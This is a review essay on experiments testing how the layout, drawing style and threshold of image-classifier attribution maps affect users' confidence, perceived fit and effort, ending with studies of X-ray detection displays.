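Overlaying raised confidence for every style, and even the lowest-scoring overlay scored about 0.3 points higher than the best separate map. These reconstructed scores are more useful than the mean the paper prints for the separate point cloud. That mean, −0.25, is impossible on a scale from 1 to 7 and may be a coefficient from the statistical model. The other published means and differences agree with one another, apart from rounding.

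In their abstract, Karran and colleagues write that low morphological clarity "positively impacts Human-AI trust". In their discussion, which is the better guide, they decline to conclude that low clarity raises confidence overall, because the effect appears only when the map is shown separately. This experiment gives a developer who has already decided on overlays no reason to expect more confidence from a point cloud than from an outline.

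The researchers offer two explanations for the point cloud's advantage on black. One is that more information makes a system seem more transparent, even when much of it is noise. They cite work on automatic comment moderation in which people found an algorithm more trustworthy when they received more information about it. The other is that participants could recognise the object. In a map for the label "monkey", the dots on black show the shape of the monkey's head, while the heatmap and the outline are too abstract to recognise.

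The results fit better with the idea that users gain confidence from recognising the object. If extra information raised confidence by itself, the point cloud should have scored highest among the overlays too, but it did not. An overlay always shows the object, because the photograph is underneath. A point cloud on black shows a rough sketch of it, and the other two separate maps show hardly anything recognisable. The six scores follow this order, with the overlays highest, then the separate point cloud, then the other two separate maps.

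This explanation is a little worrying. Someone who makes out a monkey's face in the dots learns that the picture contains a monkey, which the photograph already showed, but may take the face as a sign that the classifier recognised the monkey as a person would. A map that picks out edges can look like a monkey without showing which edges determined the classifier's answer, or whether the classifier would recognise a different monkey.

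### Where the half point could come from

Karran and colleagues suggest that overlays have an advantage because they save effort, in line with cognitive fit theory. This is plausible, but the online experiment did not measure effort or whether participants had correctly matched the map to the photograph. The researchers examined effort in their laboratory experiment by measuring participants' pupil size.

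A more basic gap in the design is that no participant saw a trial without a map, so we can't tell from the results whether overlays raise confidence or separate black maps lower it. If people who saw only the photographs and the label would have averaged 5.0, then the overlay added nothing and the separate maps lowered confidence by half a point, perhaps by confusing people. Karran and colleagues allow for something like this when they write that a badly fitting explanation may have no effect on confidence, or even a negative one, compared with no explanation. The distinction matters a great deal to a developer deciding whether to show a map at all, but hardly matters to one choosing between the two layouts.

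Every condition showed the original photograph. This rules out the simplest explanation of the gap, that people with separate maps couldn't see the image being classified. The gap might well be larger in software that replaces the photograph with a map on black. But the clean copy of the image also protected overlays from the weakness that worried Sundararajan and colleagues, so the experiment provides little evidence about software in which the overlay is the only view of the image.

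Participants with overlays also saw the photograph twice, once on its own and once under the map. A useful control would be an overlay with a meaningless map, such as one computed for a different picture. If confidence rose just as much with that overlay, the explanation itself would not be the cause. This is plausible, because Müller found that map quality had surprisingly little effect on people's performance in the user studies she reviewed. In one experiment, participants judged the ages of faces about as accurately with distorted maps as with normal ones. Her finding concerns performance rather than confidence, but a map that people barely use for the task could still reassure them.

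Only the heatmaps came from Grad-CAM, so differences between them and the other drawing styles may also reflect the attribution method. Müller describes one study in which participants could tell with Grad-CAM maps whether a classifier relied on a flaw in its data, but performed at chance with Integrated Gradients. In many other studies the method made no difference. The point cloud and the outline share a method, so the difference of 0.223 between them on black is the clearest evidence about drawing style. But these two styles differ in more than precision, since the outline also leaves out the less important regions.

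The dots and outlines were also laid over greyscale images, while the heatmaps were laid over colour ones. The three overlays scored about the same, which could mean that neither colour nor style matters, or that their effects cancelled out. These problems affect the main result on layout less, because it compares the overlaid and separate versions of the same kind of map. Overlaying raised scores by about 0.53 points both for heatmaps on colour images and for outlines on greyscale ones, so background colour probably does not explain the gain.

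Participants saw all six displays mixed at random, which may have exaggerated the differences between the displays. An outline on black probably looks worse just after a clear overlay than it would on its own, and participants could easily notice the layout changing. Most software gives its users only one layout, so an experiment that showed each group a single layout would be a better guide to normal use, and the differences might be smaller.

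The first limitation Karran and colleagues list is that some pairs of photographs were very similar, such as two close-ups of an elephant's face, and others were not, such as two dogs of different breeds. Participants might be more confident about a picture that resembles the last one. The researchers worry that this biased the results, but they randomised which display went with which pair, so the differences in similarity should mostly have added noise. The same applies to the ambiguity, familiarity and complexity of the images. The researchers say they used these as control variables, but the model they describe adjusts only for whether the label was correct.

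They also regret leaving out participants' backgrounds and their general willingness to trust AI. Neither could easily produce the average gap, since each person served as their own comparison, but experts might respond to the layout less than novices. The use of a single classifier is a more serious limit. Another network could produce maps that highlight stranger parts of the image, and an overlay would make this easier to see, which could plausibly lower confidence.

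Karran and colleagues restrict their main conclusion to tasks that need no precise knowledge, such as recognising a common object, but their design advice is broader. They recommend overlays for quick, repetitive decisions. For considered decisions, such as a diagnosis from a medical image, they suggest separate and precise maps, which might push users to reason more slowly and deliberately. The advice on overlays has some support if the aim is simply to raise confidence. The advice on separate maps is speculative, because nobody in the experiment made a diagnosis or any other decision that called for deliberation.

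### Confidence after right and wrong labels

The analysis that would say most about calibration is missing. Karran and colleagues report that overlays raised confidence, and that correct labels raised it too, but they don't report whether overlays raised it by the same amount after correct and wrong labels. The published averages are compatible with very different answers. Three invented cases show this:

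| Invented case | Overlaid, correct label | Overlaid, wrong label | Separate, correct label | Separate, wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlay helps equally | 5.50 | 4.52 | 5.04 | 4.06 |
| Overlay adds confidence only after correct labels | 5.73 | 4.29 | 4.81 | 4.29 |
| Overlay adds confidence only after wrong labels | 5.27 | 4.75 | 5.27 | 3.83 |

Each row reproduces the published means of 5.01 and 4.55 for the two layouts and 5.27 and 4.29 for correct and wrong labels. In the second row, overlays make people much better at telling good classifications from bad ones: the means for correct and wrong labels differ by 1.44 points with overlays and by 0.52 with separate maps. In the third row these differences are reversed, and overlays make the classifier's failures harder to notice.

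Other research gives some reason to expect either outcome. Müller found that when people's task was to judge the AI itself, saliency maps tended to help more when the AI was wrong. An overlay that makes the map easier to read might strengthen this benefit. But she also describes an experiment in which well-placed, easily interpreted maps led participants to agree with the AI whether or not it was correct. She suggests that maps failed to expose errors in several studies because they looked almost identical for correct and incorrect answers. If Xception mistakes an elephant for some other animal, the map may still highlight the elephant. An overlay would then make it obvious that the classifier had relied on the right part of the image, and users might forgive the wrong label.

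The experiment produced about 2,100 ratings after wrong labels, roughly half with each layout, which should be enough to detect a sizeable difference between the layouts. A still better analysis would compare each rating with how Xception classified the second photograph, which is what participants had to predict. Karran and colleagues offer to share their raw data, so other researchers could try the first analysis without recruiting anyone, and the second too if the data include Xception's classifications of the second photographs.

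## The eye-tracking experiment with 19 people, and whether the result has been repeated

Karran and colleagues suspected that overlays raise confidence because they take less effort to understand, and they ran a second experiment to test this. In a laboratory, 19 people rated their confidence in the classifier while an eye tracker measured their pupils, which widen during mental effort. Pupils widened less with overlays than with separate maps. But the researchers could not show that lower effort made people more confident, and 19 people were too few to settle whether it does.

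Hudon, Demazure and colleagues (2021) reported preliminary findings from this experiment in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a chapter in the conference volume *Information Systems and Neuroscience*. The same five researchers then wrote the 2022 paper, which presents the experiment as its second study and adds an analysis of whether effort explains the change in confidence.

### One picture at a time

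The participants were 25 years old on average, and each received 30 Canadian dollars. They completed 60 trials, each with a photograph of a different kind of object, and saw each of the six displays ten times in random order. The classifier, attribution methods and drawing styles were the same as in the online experiment.

In the laboratory, where the researchers measured pupils, participants saw the photograph, label and map one after another instead of together on one screen. Karran and colleagues explain the extra effort of separate maps partly by saying that users must keep looking back and forth between the map and the photograph. Participants could do that online, but nobody measured their pupils there. In the laboratory, the photograph was no longer on screen when the map appeared, so any extra effort would have come from remembering it. Software that shows both pictures at once might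 not require that effort.

Participants rated their confidence, again on a seven-point scale, for similar objects in general and not one particular picture. This is closer to what people usually mean by confidence in a system, and the answer can't depend on how much two photographs look alike. But the ratings can't be compared with any outcome, so the experiment can't show whether overlays improved calibration.

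### Wider pupils with separate maps

Hudon and colleagues recorded pupil size as a percentage change from a baseline taken while participants looked at a neutral image. Using percentages makes people with large and small pupils comparable. They report that pupils were 1.27% wider than the baseline with overlays and 3.05% wider with separate maps. For a pupil 4 millimetres across, the difference between the two conditions is about 0.07 millimetres.

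The average hides a reversal. Hudon and colleagues give the figure for the separate heatmap, −0.35%, and an average of 0.20% for heatmaps in both layouts. If both layouts count equally, the overlaid heatmap must have been at about 0.75%, and the averages for the other two styles follow:

| Style | Overlaid | Separate |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 0.75% | −0.35% |
| Point cloud and outline, averaged | 1.5% | 4.8% |
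| All three styles | 1.27% | 3.05% |

Overlaying the map reduced pupil size for the point cloud and outline combined, but slightly increased it for the heatmap. Hudon and colleagues suggest that the heatmap on black was so abstract that participants gave up on it and made a snap judgement. This is plausible, since that display also received some of the lowest confidence ratings. If so, a small pupil can result from either an easy display or a user who has stopped trying, which makes pupil size a poor guide to how well a display fits the task.

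The statistics in the 2021 chapter also overstate how much data there was. The test of layout is F(1, 189) = 20.99, but the second number in parentheses should be 18, one less than the number of people. The 189 almost certainly comes from multiplying 19 people by 10 repetitions and subtracting one, so the analysis seems to have treated each person as ten different people. The 2022 paper has a test with about the right number, t(17) = 5.26, which is still strong evidence that people's pupils differed between the layouts.

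It is less certain that this difference reflects effort, because pupils also respond to light, and an image on black is usually darker than a photograph. Karran and colleagues therefore measured the light with a sensor 70 centimetres from the screen. The six displays averaged between 1.607 and 1.67 lux, compared with 1.59 for the idle screen, and the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.621).

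The light readings were almost identical, and the highest came from the outline on black, though I'd expect a photograph to give off far more light than a few green lines.

The sensor may have been too crude to detect differences that affect the eye, or the 1.67 may be a misprint. Differences in brightness would also explain the pupil sizes well. Pupils were largest for thin green marks on black, presumably the darkest pictures, and smallest for the heatmap on black, whose broad coloured patches are probably brighter.

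Other researchers have been more cautious about pupil size. *Expert gaze as a usability indicator of medical AI decision support systems*, an eye-tracking study of dentists, leaves it out because the experiment did not control for other influences on it. Pupil size can also reflect mental states other than effort. In *What the eyes, confidence, and partner's identity can tell*, changes in pupil size were related to people's confidence in their own decisions, and the rate of change is thought to follow arousal. If doubt widens the pupil, wide pupils could be a result of low confidence rather than a cause.

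### Did the layout change confidence in the laboratory?

There is little published evidence for Karran and colleagues' claim that the second study confirms the first. They cite the 2021 chapter for significant effects of layout, clarity and their interaction on confidence, all with p below 0.001, but the tests in that chapter are of pupil size. Hudon and colleagues chart the confidence ratings and describe some of them in the text. The overlaid point cloud scored highest, and the point cloud also scored highest among the separate maps. The second result matches the online experiment.

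The 2022 paper may contain the missing test under the wrong name. Karran and colleagues report the indirect effect of layout on confidence, the part that passes through effort, as t(18) = 2.13 with p = 0.47. That t value gives a p value of about 0.047, and the simplest explanation for the mismatch is a missing zero.

But with the corrected p value, the indirect effect would be significant, while the paper concludes that it is not. The figure reported for the indirect effect is probably the *total* effect of layout on confidence. With 19 people, a simple comparison of two layouts has 18 degrees of freedom, and the paper reports the matching figure for clarity, t(18) = 2.33, as an effect on confidence.

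If this reading is right and the effect ran in the direction the researchers describe, people in the laboratory were more confident with overlays, but the difference was only just significant. The effect size was about 0.5 (the t value of 2.13 divided by the square root of 19), compared with 1.1 for the same measure online. If the laboratory participants had favoured overlays as consistently as the online ones, the t value would have been around 4.8. The weaker result is a little surprising because the laboratory participants had to remember the photograph, which should have put separate maps at a greater disadvantage. But the estimate is very rough with so few people, and variation between correct and wrong labels may have added noise.

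### Effort as a go-between

Mediation analysis asks how much of an effect passes through something in between. Here the proposed chain is that an overlay reduces effort, and reduced effort raises confidence. The analysis estimates each link and multiplies them:

$$\text{indirect effect} = a \times b$$

The first link, $a$, is how much the layout changes pupil size, and the second, $b$, is how much confidence changes with each unit of pupil size when the layout is held fixed. Suppose overlays reduced pupil widening by 2 percentage points, and each point of reduction raised confidence by 0.1. The indirect effect would be 0.2 points on the rating scale. If overlays raised confidence by 0.5 points in total, the other 0.3 would have come from something other than the change in pupil size.

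Karran and colleagues estimated the uncertainty with a Monte Carlo method, which drew 5,000 pairs of plausible values for the two links, multiplied each pair, and took the range containing the middle 95% of the products. The range was −0.885 to 0.408 for layout and −0.615 to 0.655 for clarity. Both ranges include zero, so the experiment did not establish that either effect passes through effort.

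The intervals are too wide to support Karran and colleagues' conclusion that cognitive load does not mediate the effect on confidence. If they are in rating points, as seems likely, the interval for layout is wide enough for cognitive load to account for a rise of at least 0.4 points, whichever layout the researchers coded as the higher value. The entire gain from overlays online was 0.46, so cognitive load could explain none of an effect that size or almost all of it. The results do count against an indirect effect of a full point or more.

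The second link is the main weakness. Everyone saw both layouts, so the evidence for it depends largely on whether the people whose pupils changed most between layouts also changed their ratings most. That comparison has only 19 data points, however many trials each person completed. With so few, a correlation must be about 0.46 to reach significance, and the true correlation must be about 0.6 for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Correlations that strong between a bodily measure and a questionnaire rating would be unusual.

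The result for clarity is harder still to interpret. There were three drawing styles, but a single t value compares only two things, and the paper doesn't specify which styles went into the comparison. Karran and colleagues also contradict themselves about effort among the overlays, writing in one sentence that load fell as clarity rose and that the least clear style had the lowest load. Hudon and colleagues had found no significant difference between the overlays.

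### Why effort and confidence could still be correlated

The 2021 chapter seems to suggest the opposite. Hudon and colleagues found that confidence was lower when pupils were wider (correlation −0.12, p < 0.001), and took this as support for the idea that displays requiring less effort produce more confidence. The correlation is weak, since pupil size accounts for only about 1.4% of the variation in ratings. The calculation also treats about 1,138 single trials from 19 people as independent, so the p value is too small.

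Even if the correlation between wider pupils and lower confidence is real, it does not conflict with the mediation result, because it could come from differences between images or between participants. An odd photograph or a surprising label could widen the pupils and lower confidence whatever the layout. Some participants may also have had wider pupils and given lower ratings throughout. In both cases, the correlation would appear across trials even if effort played no part in the advantage of overlays.

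Layout could also affect pupil size and confidence separately, but this would explain only a small part of the −0.12 correlation between them. Layout accounted for about 2% of the variation in pupil size. Even if it accounted for 10% of the variation in confidence, the two effects together would produce a correlation of only about −0.04. The rest must come from something else, such as differences between pictures or people.

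The results for individual displays don't fit the effort explanation well. Among the separate maps, participants had the widest pupils and the highest confidence with the point cloud, and the narrowest pupils and some of the lowest confidence with the heatmap. Hudon and colleagues suggest that the dense dots helped people recognise the object, which reduced their uncertainty despite the effort. This agrees with the online results, where confidence seemed to depend on whether participants could make out the object.

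### No independent test so far

The evidence for overlays comes from two datasets, one from 206 people and one from 19. The 2021 chapter and the second study of 2022 use the same 19 people, so they count as one piece of evidence. The two datasets are not fully independent, because the same group collected both using the same classifier and the same ways of making maps, and both papers describe the same check of the photographs by 18 judges. If something about these pictures or maps favours overlays, it would affect both experiments.

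Searches of arXiv, PubMed and the wider web up to December 2026 found no independent experiment that compares overlaid with separate attribution maps and measures confidence. The searches did not cover every paper that cites the HEC Montréal work, so they may have missed a small test. Other evidence suggests that such tests are rare. Only two of the 68 user studies in Müller's review varied how a map was drawn, and neither compared these layouts. But her review excludes self-reported trust, so it would have missed a study that measured only confidence. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, also observe that most studies keep the presentation of explanations fixed. Their own experiment varied the drawing style but not the layout.

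Two user studies come close to the question but don't test it. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), participants saw a heatmap beside a masked copy of the image and had to name the object. The study compared four attribution methods, all in the same layout. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) used a more relevant measure, asking 65 graduate students to rate on a five-point scale whether an explanation made them trust the model's classification. But the maps differed in how the underlying model had been trained, not in whether they were overlaid on the image.

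In *Diagnostic decisions of specialist optometrists exposed to ambiguous deep-learning outputs*, participants trusted an AI more when its output included segmentation overlays, which mark out regions of an image, than when it had no overlay (p = 0.029). This does not replicate the eye-tracking result, because the study did not compare overlays with separate maps. The extra trust could have come from the additional information, and a separate picture of the same regions might have raised trust just as much.

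The advantage of overlays is thus untested outside the original group. The lack of a replication isn't a good reason to doubt the original result, though a reasonably large experiment that made the same comparison and found little or no gap would be. Four years without a contradiction don't support the result either, since apparently nobody has tried to repeat it.

If the true effect is as small as the laboratory figure suggests, a replication with about 45 people who each see both layouts would have a 90% chance of detecting it. If each person saw only one layout, as in most software, detecting a difference of half a standard deviation would take about 85 people per group. Using a different classifier and new photographs would also show whether the result depends on the original materials.

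## Heatmaps, contours and masks: how drawing style changes the perceived match with an object, 2023

People often start reading an attribution map by checking whether the bright part falls on the object. Zhao and colleagues studied this check by itself. They showed 90 people Grad-CAM maps drawn as heatmaps, contours or plain masks, and asked which drawings captured a particular object in a photograph. Participants approved of masks less than the other two styles, except when the map barely overlapped the object. They also accepted maps that extended beyond the object more readily than maps that covered only part of it. They did not rate their confidence in the classifier, so the results are only indirect evidence about confidence.

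### Judging the match before judging the classifier

Zhao and colleagues divide the use of an attribution map into three stages. A user first perceives the photograph and the map, noticing, for example, a beagle's head and legs and the bright patches on its head, body and hind legs. The user then judges how well the two match. Finally, the user draws a conclusion about the classifier, such as whether it will label the photograph "beagle".

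A misleading match between map and object can lead the user to predict the network's answer wrongly. If the map covers a dog well, the user may expect "beagle" when the network answers "grass". If the map misses much of the dog, the user may expect a wrong answer when the network is right. Drawing style can therefore influence the user's opinion of the classifier by changing how well the map appears to match the object.

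The researchers acknowledge that users judge a classifier by more than how well the map matches the object. Participants in the HEC Montréal experiments could also see the classifier's label, and an obviously right or wrong label could easily outweigh a slightly better or worse match.

### What the participants saw

The photographs came from ImageNet-S, a subset of ImageNet in which annotators have traced the exact shape of each object. Zhao and colleagues removed offensive or unfamiliar content, low-resolution pictures and animals that were hard to spot, and added rescaled and cropped versions of the rest. They used Grad-CAM to compute a map for each of the five highest-scoring labels from ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, then discarded near-duplicates, which left about three maps per photograph. A map for the network's fourth guess may well highlight some other part of the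 scene, so a poor match in this experiment doesn't show that the network's top answer was wrong or badly founded.

Each participant saw one of three styles. A *mask* shows the pixels whose scores exceed a threshold, without showing how those scores differ. A *contour* drawing has five lines, each joining points with the same score, like the height lines on a hiking map. A *heatmap* colours every pixel on a scale from dark red to bright yellow.

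The researchers also varied the range of scores on display. They scaled each map so that its scores $t$ ran from 0 to 1, and converted a score into a position $v$ on the colour scale:

$$v(t) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } t \le p_0 \\ \dfrac{t - p_0}{p_1 - p_0} & \text{if } p_0 < t \le p_1 \\ 1 & \text{if } t > p_1 \end{cases}$$

Scores up to $p_0$ get the darkest colour and scores above $p_1$ get the brightest. Lowering $p_1$ is the same as the clipping that Sundararajan and colleagues used on the fireboat map. If $p_0$ and $p_1$ are equal, every score gets one of these two colours and the result is a mask. For contours, the researchers kept the colour scale fixed and varied the score of the lowest line.

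On each trial, participants saw a large photograph with the object outlined and a three-by-three grid of versions of one map. The versions had the same style and differed only in display range. According to Zhao and colleagues, each cell of the grid showed the original photograph next to the map, so the layout was closer to a separate display than to an overlay. They give no opacity for blending the two, and describe an overlay only in a prototype tool they later built for designers.

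Participants selected every version that faithfully captured the object, or none. The instructions said that the highlighted regions should mostly cover the object, mostly stay within it, and include its most characteristic parts. The final experiment showed nine versions together because answers in early trials, which showed one at a time, varied a lot and depended heavily on the order of the maps.

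Of the 90 participants, 49 came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research, and 41 were college students. The Prolific recruits were at least 22 years old and had an undergraduate degree. Everyone had to pass a four-trial test with clear-cut maps before starting the 60 trials, which took about an hour and paid $10. Each participant saw only one style, with 30 people per style. This kept contrast between styles from exaggerating the differences, as it may have done at HEC Montréal, but differences between individuals make the comparison less precise.

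To describe how each map related to its object, the researchers took three measures from *Shared Interest* (2021), a method by Boggust and colleagues for comparing a model's important features with those that people consider relevant:

- *Ground-truth coverage* is the share of the object that the map marks.
- *Saliency coverage* is the share of the marked area that lies on the object.
- *Intersection over union* (IoU) is the area that belongs to both the object and the map, divided by the area that belongs to at least one of them.

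Each participant saw 20 maps that overestimated the object, 20 that underestimated it and 20 that partly matched it. An overestimating map covers at least 75% of the object, but at most 25% of its marked area lies on the object. An underestimating map covers at most 25% of the object, and at least 75% of its marked area lies on the object. In a partial match, both measures lie between 35% and 65%. To determine the marked area, the researchers set a threshold at the midpoint between a map's lowest and highest scores.

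IoU can never exceed either kind of coverage, so the overestimating and underestimating maps had an IoU of at most 0.25. The researchers also excluded any of these maps with an IoU below 0.05. They wanted doubtful cases because they expected people to judge a map that clearly fits or clearly misses the object the same way in any drawing style.

### The same scores at three thresholds

An invented row of sixteen pixels shows how much the threshold can change. The object occupies the four pixels in bold:

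0.15, 0.15, 0.2, 0.25, 0.3, 0.4, **0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 0.7**, 0.4, 0.3, 0.25, 0.2, 0.15, 0.15

A mask of this row could look like any of the following:

| Threshold | Pixels marked | Share of the object marked | Share of marked pixels on the object | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 | 100% | 25% | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 25% | 100% | 0.25 |

Changing the threshold changes what the classifier seems to have responded to, even though the network and its scores stay the same. At 0.5, it seems to have picked out the object perfectly. At 0.1, it seems to have responded to the whole scene, and at 0.95 to a single detail.

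A heatmap with the full range from 0 to 1 is less misleading. It shows the object at 70% to 100% of the colour scale and the pixel on either side at 40%, so a viewer can tell those two pixels mattered less. But if the designer sets the range from 0.1 to 0.4, the two pixels become as bright as the object, which then seems to be six pixels wide.

### Masks are less forgiving

Zhao and colleagues counted how many of the nine versions each participant accepted. The number rose with IoU in all three styles, but more steeply for contours and heatmaps than for masks. The slopes were 8.53 accepted versions per unit of IoU for contours, 7.96 for heatmaps and 4.36 for masks, each with a margin of about 1.67. IoU never increased by a full unit in this experiment, but going from 0.05 to 0.25 added about 1.7 accepted contour drawings, 1.6 heatmaps and 0.9 masks. The slopes differed significantly overall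 (F(2, 662) = 7, p = 0.0009), although those for contours and heatmaps did not differ from each other.

The three styles differed clearly when maps overestimated the object. On average, participants accepted 4.24 of the nine contour drawings, 3.90 of the heatmaps and only 2.63 of the masks, each with a margin of about 0.41. Style on its own had no significant effect (F(2, 332) = 1.44), but the model gives each style its own slope, so this test compares the styles only for maps with no overlap, which people would reject in any style.

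For one map of a polar bear, a participant accepted six of the nine heatmaps, while another accepted three of the nine masks. The first participant seems to have ignored the dimmer areas around the bear and tolerated a dark gap at its waist. A mask either removes dim areas or makes them look as important as everything else, and here the gap split the bear in two.

Counting accepted versions measures how many settings work, so a style can do well even if its best version is no better than the best version of another style. A mask with a very low threshold fills most of the picture, and one with a very high threshold shrinks to a spot, so several of the nine masks were almost bound to fail. A contour drawing that starts at a low score, however, still has inner lines around the peak. The experiment is good evidence that contours and heatmaps tolerate a poorly chosen setting, but a well-chosen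 mask might look just as well aligned.

These results are compatible with the online experiment at HEC Montréal, which found no effect of precision on confidence among overlaid maps. Zhao's participants saw maps beside the photograph, judged cases chosen to be doubtful and answered a different question. They also rated mental effort, and their ratings averaged 5.6 for contours and 4.97 for heatmaps. The researchers conclude that contours are more demanding, but I treat this as tentative because the margins, about 0.47 on each average, overlap.

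### People forgive a map that covers too much

Participants accepted 3.59 of the nine versions when the map overestimated the object, about 50% more than the 2.41 they accepted when it underestimated it. The model adjusts for IoU, so greater overall overlap does not explain the preference. In the invented row, the thresholds of 0.1 and 0.95 both give an IoU of 0.25, but these results suggest that most people would prefer the 0.1 threshold.

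One participant accepted eight of nine contour drawings for a map that overestimated the area of some hay, while another accepted three of nine for a map that underestimated the area of a teddy bear. When the object was small, people tended to be satisfied as long as the bright contours enclosed it. This preference was stronger with contours and heatmaps than with masks, probably because viewers can treat the dimmer area outside the object as unimportant.

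The instructions may have contributed. The first two criteria treat covering too much and covering too little equally, but the third is whether the map includes the object's most characteristic parts. A map can meet that criterion while covering the bear and a lot of snow, but not if it omits the bear's head.

This tolerance could be a problem when the network relies on the object's surroundings. A network that recognises polar bears partly by the snow might produce a map that covers both. A user satisfied that the map covers the bear would then overlook the highlighted snow, which is the best clue that the network could fail on a bear in a zoo.

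The researchers also found that people accepted underestimating maps most often at low thresholds, which enlarge the marked area, and overestimating maps most often at higher thresholds, which shrink it. A designer who knows where the object is can therefore often improve the apparent match by adjusting the threshold.

### Maps with nearly two-valued scores

Zhao and colleagues also report that people more readily accept "binary-like" maps, in which most scores are close to one of two values. They measured this with entropy, which is low for such maps and higher when scores are spread out. In the analysis of accepted versions, the average effect of entropy was uncertain, at −0.48 with a margin of 0.80, but it was more pronounced for overestimating maps. For one overestimating map, of a bird, entropy was low and people approved six of the nine heatmaps. They approved two for another, of a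 rose hip, whose scores were spread in a complicated pattern.

A second analysis gives much clearer evidence. It estimated the chance that people would accept each individual version. The coefficients for entropy were −2.05 for masks and −1.85 for contours. Entropy runs from 0 to 1, and an increase of 0.1 lowers the odds of acceptance by about 19% for masks and 17% for contours.

Part of this effect follows from the design of the experiment. If a map contains only two values, every threshold between them produces the same mask, so a participant who accepts one version should accept all nine. If the scores are scattered, the nine versions look different, and participants will probably reject some. But participants should also reject all nine versions of a two-valued map that misses the object. The average advantage therefore depends on the maps in the sample, and making a map look more binary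 won't necessarily improve it.

### From the apparent match to confidence

A designer can change how well a map seems to match an object without changing the classifier. This could worsen calibration if users become more confident when the match looks better, but Zhao and colleagues tested only the perceived match, not its effect on confidence. They chose a task that would keep people's expectations of the classifier from influencing their judgement, which makes the finding about perception clearer.

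Changing the settings can't fix every map. For a photograph of a microphone, the researchers' statistical model predicted that people would reject the contour drawing at every setting, because the map also covered the hand. The results come from laypeople looking at Grad-CAM maps, whose smooth blobs respond to a threshold differently from the scattered dots of Integrated Gradients.

Changing how a map looks does not necessarily change what people do. Müller describes an experiment in which people performed equally well whether the software drew the map as a heatmap or blurred parts of the image.

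In *See What I Mean?*, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025) showed 455 participants heatmaps in three colour scales, including Cividis, which is designed for people with colour vision deficiency. Participants judged whether an AI's predictions were correct and rated their confidence. Their accuracy was 51.4%, about what guessing would give, but their average confidence was 73%. If they meant that percentage as their chance of being right, they were overconfident by more than 20 points.

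Labarta and colleagues conclude that the colour scale affects confidence but not accuracy. However, they report no tests that compare one scale with another. Their tests compare the 78 participants who had visual impairments with the 377 others, separately for each scale. Participants with impairments were less confident overall, and the gap was wider with Cividis and a scale called Coolwarm than with plain blue, white and red. This pattern is also uncertain, because the p values for Cividis and Coolwarm are too large for the stated effects and sample sizes, which suggests that far fewer than 455 people contributed to those two comparisons.

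### Letting users filter and label the map

A designer can also let users choose the threshold. *Interactivity x Explainability* (Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 24 people and mock-up explanations of a model that identifies birds. Half the participants knew a lot about machine learning, and half of each group knew a lot about birds. Each participant used three kinds of explanation, including a heatmap, in one static and three interactive versions. For each of these twelve displays, they had to name the most and least important parts of the bird.

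One interactive version had a filtering slider, which in the heatmap replaced the colours with a mask that grew or shrank as the user moved the slider. The researchers left out the colour gradient because a mask on top of it would have made the bird hard to see. In another version, when the user pointed at the heatmap, a dot appeared on the nearest part of the bird and a label below named that part. Panigrahi and colleagues call these labels "overlays", but the term doesn't refer to placing the map on the photograph.

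Twelve participants said filtering made the explanations less overwhelming because they could control how much they saw. Some started with everything and removed information, while others added it gradually. Eighteen liked the labels, and one said that, despite the extra content, "it doesn't feel like more information". Participants found it significantly easier to connect the explanation to parts of the photograph with the labelled version than with any other, and they preferred it to the static display. Their ratings of how well they understood the model did not differ significantly between versions.

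These answers cover all three kinds of explanation, so they may not apply equally to heatmaps. The heatmap slider also changed two things at once, giving users control and removing the colour gradient. The study did not measure trust or confidence, and Panigrahi and colleagues call for controlled experiments that do.

They also warn that interactive explanations could encourage confirmation bias, with users making changes until the explanation agrees with what they already believe. Their example is a third interactive version, which let users edit the bird and watch the explanation change. A threshold slider carries a similar risk. A user who expects the classifier to look at the beak can raise the threshold until only the beak remains, or lower it until the mask includes the beak. Starting every user at the same default setting would at least show them one view they had not chosen to suit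 their expectations.

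## Highlighting styles on X-ray images

Software that looks for disease on X-rays can mark what it finds with an outline, a heatmap, or both. Several groups have tested these styles with doctors, comparing one overlay with another or an overlay with text. None of them tested a map shown without the X-ray beneath it. They mostly measured how accurately doctors read the images or which style they liked, and only one group recorded how confident doctors were in their decisions.

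### Outlines and heatmaps on chest X-rays

*Methods of Visualizing the Results of an Artificial-Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection System* (Hong, Hwang and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in which five trainee radiologists in Seoul read 249 chest X-rays with the help of a commercial detection program. All the patients had come to an emergency department with acute respiratory symptoms. The program marks suspected abnormalities, such as nodules or a collapsed lung, and gives each a likelihood score from 0 to 100%. It hides marks that score below 15%.

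The trainees read every X-ray three times, at least a month apart, and saw a different overlay each time: a closed line around the suspected area, a heatmap, or both. The order was random. They decided whether the patient had an abnormality that needed further tests or treatment, and described up to three findings. An experienced chest radiologist used CT scans to establish the correct answers and found a significant abnormality in 162 of the X-rays (65%).

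| | Closed line | Heatmap | Both | Program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 68.2% | 70.3% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| Accuracy | 75.2% | 76.5% | 77.0% | 77.8% |
| Abnormalities detected | 63.9% | 66.8% | 67.5% | 81.4% |

Sensitivity is the share of abnormal X-rays on which the reader correctly identified at least one key finding. Sensitivity (p = 0.007) and accuracy (p = 0.037) were both significantly higher with the combined display than with the closed line. Trainees detected more individual abnormalities with the heatmap (p = 0.043) and the combined display (p = 0.004) than with the line. The heatmap and the combined display did not differ significantly on any of these measures.

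The gains are small. Five trainees each read 162 abnormal X-rays, so a gain of 3.3 points in sensitivity means about 27 more correct readings out of 810, or five per trainee. Hong and colleagues don't mention correcting for the number of comparisons. If we multiply the p values by three to account for the three pairs of displays, only the combined display's advantages in sensitivity and detection remain significant.

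The trainees were less sensitive than the program, so they must have rejected many correct marks. They also rejected many false alarms. Their specificity, the share of normal X-rays they recognised as normal, was about 89% with every display, compared with 70.1% for the program alone. The combined display therefore raised sensitivity without making the trainees accept more false alarms. This is encouraging evidence about reliance, but the trainees never rated their confidence in the program or in their own readings.

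It is also hard to attribute the gain to the drawing style, because the heatmap's colours showed the program's score, with red for high and blue for low, rather than each region's contribution to it. The closed line had no colour, and the score appeared next to it as a number. The heatmap may have helped because its colours drew more attention, or because trainees could read the score more quickly. Testing a single-colour heatmap with the score printed beside it would separate these explanations.

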